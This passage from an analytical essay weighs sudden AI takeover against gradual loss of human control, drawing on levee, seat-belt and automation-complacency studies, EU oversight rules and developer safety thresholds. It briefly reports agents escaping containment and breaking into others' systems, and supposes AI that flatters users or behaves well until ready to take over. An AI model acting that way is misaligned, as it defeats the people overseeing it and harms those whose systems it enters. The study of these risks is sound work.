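A halt would help with slow loss of control mainly indirectly, by preserving people's leverage wherever AI still can't do their work. But like any limit on new models, it would leave organisations free to hand more work to existing ones. It would limit slow loss more reliably if it also covered how organisations use AI, but that would make an already difficult negotiation harder.

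### The case for dealing with takeover first

Someone can reject pivotal acts entirely and still think that sudden takeover deserves most of the attention. Tom Davidson of Forethought argues for prioritizing sudden takeover in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. By the time people can see an AI takeover coming, or a coup by a small group using AI, it may be too late to respond, and the AIs or people behind it will be fighting back. Slow loss of control gives more warning. People will understand it much better once it has started, and they could use powerful AI to help correct it, provided that the AI isn't sabotaging them. They will also all have a reason to act if everyone is losing power. Davidson therefore thinks that most work on slow loss of control can wait.

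The likely order of events is another reason to put sudden takeover first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thezvi considers slow loss a major problem and knows of no good solution, but accepts that things could go wrong "earlier, faster and more dramatically". A takeover in 2028, for example, would preempt a slow loss of control through delegation that might otherwise have happened by 2045. He adds that slow loss would still threaten any world that survived the other dangers.

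A simple calculation shows how strong the argument is and what it depends on. Suppose that a sudden takeover has a 10% chance of happening and that, if it doesn't, people have a 20% chance of losing control slowly and for good. A team can work on only one of the problems now, and doing so would halve that risk. If it chooses slow loss, the chance of escaping both is $0.90 \times 0.90 = 81\%$. If it chooses takeover, it can turn to slow loss afterwards. Let $x$ be the share of the slow risk that this later work removes. The chance of escaping both is then

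$$0.95 \times \bigl(1 - 0.20\,(1 - x)\bigr),$$

which is more than 81% whenever $x$ is above about 26%. In other words, the team should start with takeover even if its later work on slow loss would be only about half as effective as the same work today. If the later work achieved nothing, the chance would be 76%, and the team should have started with slow loss.

The sizes of the risks matter too. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite solved technical alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. If the risk of slow loss of control were 1% instead of 20%, working on sudden takeover first would be better even if nobody could do anything about slow loss later.

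The calculation treats the two risks as separate, which strengthens the case for putting sudden takeover first. If erosion makes shocks worse, as Kasirzadeh argues, early work on slow loss of control might reduce the damage from sudden failure too. A government can also fund both at once, so the argument is about how to divide the budget.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

Davidson's estimate is low because he doubts each part of the theory. He thinks its most convincing versions either require misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power over the rest, and that researchers already study both dangers.

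If AI did all the work in the economy, people would lose their wages, but some would still own companies, land and data centres, and AI could invest on their behalf. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running the AIs, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson expects wealth to end up with a very small number of people, rather than with AIs.

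Kulveit answers that ownership is only as reliable as the state that enforces it. Today someone who loses their savings can still work, but someone who couldn't earn wages would have nothing to fall back on. People may also own things in name only. Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, collects money on behalf of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. The comparison is weak because kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I and Louis XVI both fought to keep theirs and were beheaded, which sounds more like a takeover than a slow decline.

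Davidson thinks people with money would still decide what culture AI produces, because they would be the customers. Those who became addicted to harmful content would visibly do badly, and others would copy the people who were flourishing. But culture also shapes what customers want. If AI wrote most of what people read from childhood, their choices would be weak evidence that it was serving them.

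The two disagree most about the state. Davidson cannot see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose power to AI that was aligned with them, since they would have truthful advisers to warn them and strong reasons to make a deal with one another. Kulveit doubts that those people are as firmly in charge as they look. A ministry's AI might serve the ministry, and the minister might end up approving whatever it recommended. If the AI served the minister personally instead, a republic would be moving toward dictatorship.

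Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad at all, since people can be selfish and incompetent, and refusing to let a better-motivated and more capable AI decide could be a grave mistake. The claimants at the benefits agency, who got their money sooner, might agree with him. But someone could welcome the AI's decisions and still want the agency to keep enough assessors to reverse the handover, because the agency might be wrong about how well the AI is aligned.

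A reply to the LessWrong version of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* proposes a technical solution, corrigible AI. A corrigible AI helps people correct it, and in the demanding sense the commenter has in mind, it might warn the benefits agency that staff were losing the ability to correct it. The agency's AI is corrigible only in the weaker sense that it obeys. Even the demanding kind would have to be corrigible to someone in particular, and its owner might be content for everyone else to remain dependent.

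Jedlička, who approaches the theory from sociology, notes that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. People respond to what they think is happening, so customers who believe a bank will fail can ruin it by withdrawing their money, even if its accounts are sound. Similarly, if people expect AI to take over their work and power, the result could be strikes, new political movements or serious conflict long before it does. Jedlička calls such a break a "social singularity". The conflict could do great harm, but this would hardly be a slow, unopposed loss of control.

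### Whether people could still correct course

The case for dealing with takeover first depends on people being able to correct slow loss of control later. In the calculation, $x$ has to stay above 26%. Kulveit and colleagues argue that $x$ could fall, because people who lose power also lose the means to regain it. A board that tried to overrule its AI might see the share price collapse. Officials might no longer understand the systems behind public services well enough to change them, and persuasive AI could weaken democratic control over both.

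Extra time also helps only if people can tell that something is wrong. Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who draws on Kasirzadeh's work, compares the problem to the financial system before a crisis. Decades of deregulation let banks keep less cash in reserve. For a long time this seemed harmless because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, so no failures prompted stricter rules. The system coped with shocks until its reserves fell too low. She concludes that an accident might well lead to a ban that prevents decisive catastrophe, but is less likely to lead to one that prevents some accumulative risks.

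*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) raises the same concern about armed forces, where people might not notice subtle losses of control until they had already given up authority. It suggests that long-running studies might reveal the trend earlier, once researchers define more clearly what to look for.

Vredenburgh gives another reason to doubt that people would act in time. Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. Almost any single decision to use AI passes this test, since the added risk is tiny and the benefit is real, but applying the principle to all such decisions together would probably favor caution. The principle doesn't settle which way to apply it. She points out that decisive risk can also build up this way, because each slightly more advanced system adds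 a little to the chance of extinction. A policy that puts takeover first therefore can't rely on assessing the risk of one step at a time either.

Davidson himself gives some of the best reasons to doubt that AI will help, in an attempt to make the strongest case he could against his own view. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies and several competing groups of countries. Customers prefer AI that flatters them and plays down distant dangers, so companies stop selling models that tell unwelcome truths. Leaders come to believe their own reassuring story, and the few people who still want the truth own too little to change much. Davidson found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thinks it unlikely. He argues that AI has to be accurate where people can check it, and that this accuracy may carry over to areas where they can't.

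### Evidence that would favour each side

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* separates how much influence people have at a given moment from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Evidence that people's influence is falling would support only part of Kulveit's theory. Kulveit and Davidson disagree mainly about what happens when people try to regain that influence.

Davidson's view would gain support if organisations noticed their growing dependence on AI and reversed it before an accident forced them to. Anthropic's freeze in April 2026 is a small example of this kind of correction, although it dealt with overloaded reviewers rather than dependence on AI. His view would also gain support if customers kept paying for AI that gave them unwelcome advice, and followed it. Jedlička's objection would look stronger if strikes or elections led to lasting limits on delegation.

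Failed attempts to return work from AI to people would support Kulveit and Kasirzadeh's views, especially if those making the attempts understood the problem. A ministry might try to bring back human assessors but find nobody to train them, or a company might try and lose its customers to a rival that kept using AI. If such reversals became slower and more expensive each year, leaving the problem until later would look like a mistake.

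The claim that takeover allows no second attempt also needs evidence. OpenAI's agents escaped twice in 2026, and both times the company contained them and strengthened its safeguards. If dangerous behaviour keeps appearing first in systems that people can still stop, developers will get more practice than Yudkowsky expects, and the case for devoting nearly all effort to preventing a takeover will weaken. He would answer that an AI capable of taking over might behave well until it was ready, so recovering from earlier accidents is weak evidence that people could stop a takeover attempt.

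## Do safeguards make people less careful? Evidence from levees, cars and automation

The case for dealing with takeover first is strongest if emergency measures do no harm before they are needed. But they could make people less watchful or more willing to take risks. That would matter a great deal for slow loss of control, which depends on what people do in the years when nothing seems to go wrong. Researchers have looked for this effect for decades on floodplains, roads and simulated flight decks, where they can measure the results, and have found it in some cases but not in others.

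### Building behind a levee

A levee, a bank built along a river, can hold back the floods that come every few years, but an exceptional flood may go over it or break through. Frequent flooding discourages people from building near a river. Behind a levee, the land may stay dry for decades, so developers put houses on it, and an exceptional flood then reaches more houses than it would have without the levee. Flood researchers call this the levee effect.

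Georgic and Klaiber (2022), in *A Flood of Construction*, used a difference-in-differences study to estimate how much new levees increase housebuilding. They compared the change in housebuilding where a new levee went up with the change in areas that had no levee protection, which helps to separate the levee's effect from a housing boom that affected both. New levees raised the rate of residential development by more than 50%. The effect lasted for decades, though it shrank over time.

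More building does not necessarily make a levee a mistake. Suppose a riverside town has 1,000 houses and adds 20 a year. Each year there is a 10% chance of an ordinary flood, which does $20,000 of damage to every house, and a 1% chance of a great flood, which does $200,000. The expected damage per house each year is

$$0.10 \times 20{,}000 + 0.01 \times 200{,}000 = \$4{,}000.$$

A levee that stops ordinary floods but not great ones cuts the expected damage per house to $2,000 a year. If it also speeds up building by half, the town adds 30 houses a year instead of 20, and has 1,600 after 20 years instead of 1,400. Its expected damage is then $3.2 million a year, compared with $5.6 million without the levee. But a great flood would do $320 million of damage instead of $280 million.

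So the average loss falls while the worst loss grows. The town would have to add 90 houses a year for the extra building to cancel the whole average benefit. The figures are invented, but the pattern matters for AI because people who worry about losing control care most about the worst outcome, which may be irreversible.

It is less clear that the new residents are careless, because Georgic and Klaiber measured how much was built, not what residents believed about the flood risk. A levee makes the land behind it safer, and a family might understand the remaining risk and accept it to get a cheaper house. Building there becomes a problem when people treat the remaining risk as zero, or when somebody else will pay for the damage.

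*Quantifying the interplay between levee construction and urban expansion within the floodplains* describes three ways a levee can affect flood risk: through the hazard (the flooding itself), exposure (what is in its path) and vulnerability (how badly that is harmed). Engineers mostly control the hazard. Exposure also depends on planners, and rules against building on floodplains can limit it. In the United States, the levee effect seems to have weakened since the late 1970s as such rules took hold.

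### Peltzman and the seat belt

The idea that drivers use up extra safety by driving less carefully dates back to at least 1938. Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, quotes two researchers who argued that year that better brakes would not by themselves make driving safer. They thought a driver would soon learn that the car stops sooner and would leave less room in front.

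The economist Sam Peltzman developed a formal theory of how safeguards make people less careful, an effect now usually called risk compensation. He assumed that drivers weigh the chance of dying against what he called driving intensity, which includes speed and thrills. A safety device makes each extra bit of intensity less dangerous, so drivers choose more of it. The theory does not predict how much more, so the extra intensity could offset a tenth of the added safety or all of it.

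Peltzman thought that drivers had offset the entire safety gain by taking more risks. According to Vrolix, he studied American accidents from 1947 to 1972 and concluded that the safety rules of the 1960s had not changed the road death rate. He also found that some of the harm had shifted from drivers to pedestrians and that accidents involving property damage had increased. The summary of Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, makes a weaker claim, that the evidence is "broadly consistent with some increase in driver risk-taking".

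Other researchers soon disputed the result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited several studies in which seat belts and federal design standards had substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices seemed to far outweigh it. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, ran Peltzman's basic model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

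According to *An exploration of the offset hypothesis using disaggregate data*, most tests of the theory have found some offsetting, but they relied on aggregate data. Aggregate data make it hard to separate a change in how people drive from everything else that changed in the same years.

Seat-belt laws allowed a better test because American states introduced them at different times. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) used data from all 50 states and the District of Columbia for 1983 to 1997. It counted deaths among people in cars separately from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A driver's seat belt cannot protect a pedestrian, so if belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die as more drivers buckle up.

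Places where more people wear seat belts do have more deaths of both kinds, but people also buckle up more where the roads are dangerous, and that danger could explain the deaths. Cohen and Einav therefore looked at changes within each state and used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They argued that politics, not the number of deaths, mostly determined when a state passed its law.

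Cohen and Einav estimated that a 10% rise in seat belt use cut deaths among people in cars by about 1.3% and had no statistically significant effect on deaths among people outside them. They calculated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year.

The estimated effect on deaths outside cars is not statistically significant, but it may not be zero. The margin of error runs from roughly 2.8% fewer deaths to 2% more for each 10% rise in belt use. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year, so at the worst end of that range, careless driving would kill about 100 more. The same rise in belt use would save about 465 of the 35,000 people who died in cars each year. Drivers who wear belts may therefore take somewhat less care, but not nearly enough to cancel the benefit.

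In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt were associated with almost 9% more deaths among people outside cars, which doesn't fit their other results. The increase disappeared in another version. Cohen and Einav doubted that careless driving caused it, but they could not explain it.

The benefit to people in cars has held up well. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, a 2023 reassessment, reproduced the original estimates, added 22 years of data and used newer statistical methods. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists the reassessment as a success and reports that, in the updated estimate, the stricter laws are associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars.

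### When people compensate

In an extreme version of the theory, the psychologist Gerald Wilde proposed that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behaviour until they return to it. If so, nearly all safety engineering would be pointless, because only measures that change the target could have a lasting effect. The standard example is Sweden, which switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. According to Vrolix, deaths and injuries fell sharply while the change frightened people into driving carefully, then returned to their old level within a year.

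Wilde's theory is hard to test because nobody has a good way to measure the target level of risk. In *Risk Compensation*, Masliah (2018) repeats the traffic researcher Elvik's objection that, whether accidents fall or stay the same after a safety measure, the theory implies that the target did the same. Masliah accepts that people adapt to changes around them but sees no scientific reason why collisions should return to their earlier rate.

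It is more useful to ask which safeguards people compensate for. In a lecture that appeared in print in 2000, James Hedlund reviewed the evidence for and against the idea that people "use up" added safety. Masliah summarises the four conditions he arrived at. People are unlikely to change their behaviour in response to a safeguard if

- they do not easily notice it;
- it does not affect them, physically or mentally;
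- they have no motive to behave differently;
- someone controls their behaviour tightly.

Levees do badly on most of these. People can see that the land is dry, riverside plots are valuable, and often no rule stops them from building there. Drivers notice seat belts too, so visibility alone can't be enough to make people less careful. Perhaps wearing a belt gives most drivers little reason to go faster than they already do.

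People also respond differently to the same device. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men rode faster with a helmet but women did not. In a third study, cyclists who said they always wore a helmet got into risky situations more often than those who did not wear one. This could mean helmets encourage risk, or that people who take more risks choose to wear helmets.

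### Watching a machine that is usually right

Flood and traffic studies concern people's willingness to take risks. Complacency can also mean that people stop paying attention, and aviation researchers have tested this directly. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people took part in a flight simulation on a personal computer. They steered and managed fuel by hand while a program monitored the system for malfunctions. The program missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch.

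*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes in more detail a 24-person experiment with the same basic design. The program monitored four gauges, and 16 malfunctions occurred at unpredictable moments in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, the program was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 of the 16 malfunctions for some and 9 for others. For the other half, it switched between those two levels from block to block. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel, but warned them that the program was not completely reliable and that they were responsible for whatever it missed.

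The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people with the changeable program caught significantly more of the malfunctions it missed. After the fourth block they caught over 80%, while people with the steady program continued to catch few. The 1993 experiments also found a substantial gap, which opened after about 20 minutes.

When the program's performance was steady, people were no more alert if it missed seven malfunctions in every block than if it missed two. Parasuraman's team thought people form a view of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine always behaves the same way, but keep watching a machine that is unpredictable.

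For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters turned the program off completely to imitate a catastrophic failure. The people who had relied on the steady program improved but still did worse than the other group. Emergency measures are supposed to help in situations like this one, and relying on a consistent program had left people less prepared to take over.

Complacency was not inevitable, however. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people nothing to do except monitor the gauges, they detected the failures very efficiently, regardless of how the program behaved. Inattention seems to come from having other work to do. It does not appear to have been a sensible use of limited attention, because in the 24-person experiment the more watchful group steered and managed fuel just as well as the less watchful group.

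In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, participants did a task by hand for ten minutes, left it to the computer for ten, then did it by hand again, and repeated this cycle four times. Their performance showed no lasting decline when they returned to manual control, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to take work back from a machine. But ten minutes is very short compared with the four years in which the hypothetical benefits agency handed over its work, and Parasuraman and colleagues left open whether longer periods of automation would do more damage.

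These experiments apply more closely to AI monitoring than to kill switches. If the software that monitors agents at Anthropic and OpenAI performs steadily for months, the people who check its warnings may stop looking for what it misses. Their task is also harder than the one in the simulator, because an error in a long plan or a piece of code may look reasonable, while a pointer that drifts off centre is plainly wrong.

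The evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle whether its staff have become complacent. Reviewers checking its training environments sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, but they were also overworked, which would explain the mistakes as well as complacency would. The share of interactive sessions that employees used to set up, direct and supervise AI more than doubled between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. That looks more like extra attention than complacency, although it doesn't measure how many errors employees caught.

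### Would a kill switch have this effect?

Clerks at the benefits agency might never hear that their AI's supplier has a kill switch, and the switch would not change their daily work. By Hedlund's conditions, it is therefore unlikely to make them careless. The minister and the supplier's executives would know about the switch, and they have a motive to let the AI do more because it is faster and probably cheaper. If the switch makes anyone complacent, it is more likely to be the people who decide what to delegate than the people who check the results.

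Mark Beall predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will move into higher-stakes markets. This resembles the levee effect, in which people build more on land that a levee protects. Each new use of the AI may be safer than it would have been without the off switch, just as each house is safer with the levee than without it. But more organisations come to depend on the AI, so the damage would be greater if the switch failed or if shutting the AI down became too disruptive.

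Levees also differ from kill switches in that they stop the small floods that would have reminded people of the danger. An unused kill switch doesn't prevent small AI failures, so people can keep learning from them. Automated monitors that block agents' actions, like Anthropic's, are closer to levees, because employees who mostly see the work that gets through may come to think the agents are better behaved than they are. Such monitors are still worth having, but a manager deciding how far to trust the agents needs to see the blocked actions.

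In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warns that the act would create "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. Congress has not passed the law, and he offers no measurements to support his prediction. The effect he predicts also differs from the one Peltzman described. Peltzman's drivers took more risks because they felt protected, whereas Thierer's companies would do less for safety because they had met their legal duty, even if they knew their systems were still dangerous.

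If the law passes, researchers could test Thierer's prediction. The act would cover only companies above a revenue limit, so researchers could compare the safety work of companies just above and just below it, before and after the law takes effect. Thierer would be right if the companies above the limit cut back on voluntary testing. Very few companies are that large, though, so a single unusual one could distort the result. His argument also assumes that companies would otherwise compete on safety. They did tighten their safeguards in 2026 without a law requiring it, but mostly after their own agents had broken into other people's systems.

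None of these studies measured complacency caused by an AI emergency measure, so they apply to kill switches, thresholds or pauses only by analogy. The benefits agency could test its own staff fairly cheaply. It might ask 200 clerks to check the same set of AI decisions, containing 20 known errors, and tell a random half that the supplier has a tested kill switch. If that half caught 12 errors on average and the others caught 14, knowing about the switch would have made the clerks less watchful. A similar trial could ask managers how much work they would hand over to the AI.

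Simply comparing agencies that have kill switches with agencies that don't would be much less informative, because an agency with a riskier AI has more reason to want a switch and will probably have more accidents too. The switch would then look harmful even if it made nobody careless. Seat belts looked harmful for the same reason until Cohen and Einav accounted for people being more likely to buckle up on dangerous roads.

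## How a safeguard can justify more delegation: human oversight and the EU stop-button rule

A safeguard can increase delegation even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose the benefits agency's managers refuse to let the AI assess disability claims, but agree when someone proposes that a clerk review each assessment, with the power to overrule it. Even if the clerks check every case carefully for years, the AI now influences decisions it would have had no part in without the safeguard.

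They may have been right to. Suppose the AI would save the agency $6 million a year, and its errors would cost $10 million if nobody caught them. Without reviewers, the managers should refuse. If reviewers caught errors worth 70% of that cost, the rest would cost only $3 million and the managers should agree. In general, if the benefit is $B$, the cost of the errors is $E$ and reviewers catch a share $c$ of that cost, the use is worthwhile when

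$$B > (1-c)E.$$

Here, the agency gains only if reviewers catch more than 40%. Suppose the managers expect 70%, which would gain the agency $3 million a year. If the true figure is 50%, the agency still gains $1 million. If it is 20%, the agency loses $2 million. The reviewers still prevent $2 million of harm in that case, but the agency would have been better off without the whole arrangement. The damage therefore depends on how much people overestimate the safeguard and whether they would have refused to delegate without it.

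### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Under the rule, which appears in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

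- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too readily, a tendency known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

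Riskier or more autonomous systems must have stronger oversight. For certain systems that identify people remotely, such as by their faces, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This two-person requirement doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

The stop button halts a single system. In one way it suits slow loss of control better than the shutdown power in H.R. 9917, because an overseer at the benefits agency could press it at any time without waiting for an incident. But halting the AI in a safe state may not keep the people who depend on it safe. Even if the software stopped with every file saved and no payment half made, most claimants would still be left waiting.

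The provision on automation bias is unusual because it adds a warning about the weakness of human oversight to the rule that requires that oversight. But being aware of a bias does not remove it, and Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Unless regulators read such a minimum into the word "effectively", an organisation could probably comply without ever finding out its own value of $c$.

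The duty does not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, it was due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, entered into force six days earlier and postponed it to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2028. Evidence about how such rules work in practice therefore has to come from elsewhere.

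### Green's case against oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) makes the fullest argument that oversight rules encourage bad delegation. Green surveyed 41 documents from around the world, including laws, bills, official guidance, and manuals and court rulings on disputed American risk-assessment tools. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when a federal agency uses an algorithm in a high-impact case. The other seven, including the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, require human involvement to be "meaningful".

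Green argues that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. An agency can avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. Giving people real discretion doesn't solve the problem, because they often follow bad advice and reject good advice. London police who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges regularly override risk-assessment tools, but often to detain people the tools recommended releasing.

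Policies for meaningful oversight usually call for reviewers to understand the algorithm and weigh its advice against everything else they know. But in some studies, explaining the algorithm made people trust it more, even when it was wrong. Training can reduce automation bias but does not eliminate it. Green thinks the task itself is part of the problem. Organisations adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making the original prediction.

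He also argues that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. His best example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that COMPAS was imperfect but let judges consider its scores in sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score.

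Green finds this reasoning circular. If the scores never change a sentence, there is no reason to use them, and if they do, the court's worries about errors and fairness still apply. The court allowed COMPAS only with human oversight, and in his view it had little evidence that oversight justified allowing it.

*Loomis* is good evidence that a safeguard can justify delegation, because the court made the safeguard a condition of its approval. But it is one court's ruling, and it cannot prove that the judges would have banned COMPAS if they had doubted the safeguard. Green's other examples are weaker. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, but called it only a "second opinion" when people raised concerns. Officials there used oversight to defend the system, but they might have adopted it even without that defense.

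In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed sloppy detective work, and the companies behind the system also blamed the people using it. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and Green thinks the chief and the companies bore more responsibility than the detective. The case concerns blame after a mistake, but who gets blamed may also affect whether a system is approved in the first place. If a clerk will take the blame for the AI's errors, the manager who decides whether to use it has less to lose by approving it.

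### When oversight works

One objection to Green is that imperfect reviewers still catch some errors. Green himself cites a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an evaluation found that staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. At the benefits agency, reviewers who caught only half the errors would be good enough. Reviewers may also improve. Some experiments suggest that people work better with an algorithm if they must make a preliminary decision before seeing its recommendation. Green does not propose letting algorithms decide alone.

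However, he argues that better oversight would make some bad systems harder to oppose. If a surveillance tool is unjust even when it identifies people accurately, having skilled staff correct its mistakes leaves it unjust but removes one argument against it.

Slow loss of control raises a similar difficulty, even if the system is useful and fair. Suppose the benefits agency's reviewers at first catch errors worth 50% of the total cost, and the managers measure this correctly and approve the AI. As the agency hands over more kinds of decision, its reviewers get less practice at assessing claims. Their catch rate falls by 3% of its current value with each handover, as the agency's other skills do. The rate drops below the 40% needed at the eighth handover, in the tenth month, and ends at about 15%. The reviewers keep their legal power to overrule the AI but become worse at judging when to use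 it.

Their skill may not decline at that rate, and reviewing the AI's work could even preserve some of it. But the example shows how delegation can weaken the good reason managers had for approving it, so that a sound approval becomes unsound without anyone making a careless decision.

### Green's remedy

Green wants to replace reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. He thinks governments should rule out some uses entirely, such as police facial recognition, so the agency would first have to show that its use was not one of these. It would then consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

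If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most of the work. In mixed cases, people should decide by default, and the agency should involve the algorithm only if tests show that it improves their decisions. Developers would run these tests first with ordinary volunteers using the algorithm, and then with people who do the job.

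The public or an elected body would then have to approve the agency's report before anyone could use the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires a similar process for surveillance technology. City departments publish reports on what they want to use, and the city council discusses them at an open meeting before voting.

This would have forced the benefits agency to measure $c$ instead of guessing it, which is the main requirement missing from Article 14. The public vote would also make it harder for managers to blame clerks later. But a council that approved each proposal on its merits could still approve all forty. Managers could then cite its approval as another safeguard, perhaps a more persuasive one than a clerk's review. Green also wants agencies to keep monitoring how staff use an algorithm, including whether it erodes their sense of responsibility. That would help with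 slow loss of control if poor results could reopen the original approval. Some claimants would also wait longer for their money while the council deliberated.

### How a little control changes people's choices

It is hard to know what a court or a police force would have done without a safeguard. With individuals, researchers can test this by offering some people control and withholding it from others. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to use nine facts about each of a set of real high-school students to predict how the students had ranked on a maths test. Participants could earn a bonus for accuracy. They could use a statistical model's forecasts, though the researchers told them these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

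In the first study, which had 288 participants, only 32% of people who couldn't change the model's forecasts chose to use them instead of their own. The share was 76% among people who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could overrule 10 of the model's 20 forecasts.

The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
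|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

Being able to adjust a forecast by two percentiles gives people very little control. Even if someone moved every forecast in the right direction, the average error could fall only from 17.5 to 15.5 percentiles. Yet allowing this adjustment increased use of the model almost as much as allowing one of 10 percentiles.

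The third study, with 818 people, had two rounds. In the first, the researchers decided whether each person could adjust the model's forecasts. In the second, participants chose their own method. Of those who had been able to adjust the forecasts, 30% chose to use the model without any changes, compared with 12% of those who had not. Being able to make adjustments apparently made some people more willing to give up control entirely. Another possible explanation is that the people without control had made no forecasts of their own in the first round, so they had no feedback on how well they would have done.

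Dietvorst and colleagues see their findings as good news for managers who want people to use algorithms, and in this task they were, because the extra delegation probably made people more accurate. In the second round of the third study, people who relied on their own forecasts were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, while those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9.

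The effect extends to forecasts made by people. In a further experiment, letting participants make small adjustments raised the share who chose an algorithm's forecasts from 46% to 69%, and the share who chose another person's from 21% to 41%. People seem to like having a say, and *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) lists a desire for agency among the reasons people are reluctant to use algorithms. It also warns that federal agencies may face serious public resistance if they adopt algorithms. A visible power to override the AI might therefore help a benefits agency win over sceptical claimants and voters, however often its staff used it.

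The experiments don't establish that institutions behave this way. Each participant made a private choice for a bonus of a few dollars at most, and nobody else suffered if the forecasts were wrong. A ministry has lawyers, budgets and trade unions to consider. The minister who approves a system is rarely the clerk who can overrule it, so the minister may not feel the same control. The participants were choosing the method they preferred, whereas the managers at the benefits agency had refused to delegate because they feared harm.

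Overruling 10 forecasts out of 20 resembles the power in Article 14 to override a high-risk system's output, but none of the three studies included a stop button. A stop button might reassure people less, because it would not let them improve individual forecasts, or more, because it sounds final.

### Citing an uncrossed threshold: Claude Opus 5

A developer can also use a capability threshold to justify a release, by reporting that its model has not reached it. Anthropic did this in July 2026, when it concluded in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research in its safety policy. Anthropic wrote that Opus 5 was about as good at this work as Claude Mythos 5, but was "not close to substituting for" Anthropic's research scientists and engineers and did not dramatically accelerate progress.

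The conclusion about acceleration now looks too definite, given the later dispute over whether Anthropic's July models had crossed that threshold. "Probably does not cross" would have been easier to defend. The conclusion about replacing researchers has held up better, since METR found that people still directed the work.

Anthropic based its case on more than uncrossed thresholds. It treated Opus 5 as having reached its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns known weapons rather than new ones. Its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, from earlier in the year, includes a separate section weighing overall risks against benefits. Anthropic also judged that Opus 5 posed a "very low" alignment risk, meaning a low risk of harm from the model pursuing the wrong goals. This judgment relied partly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, an earlier model that Anthropic had also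 assessed as very low risk. Opus 5 was no more capable overall, and tests had found no new alignment properties that concerned the company.

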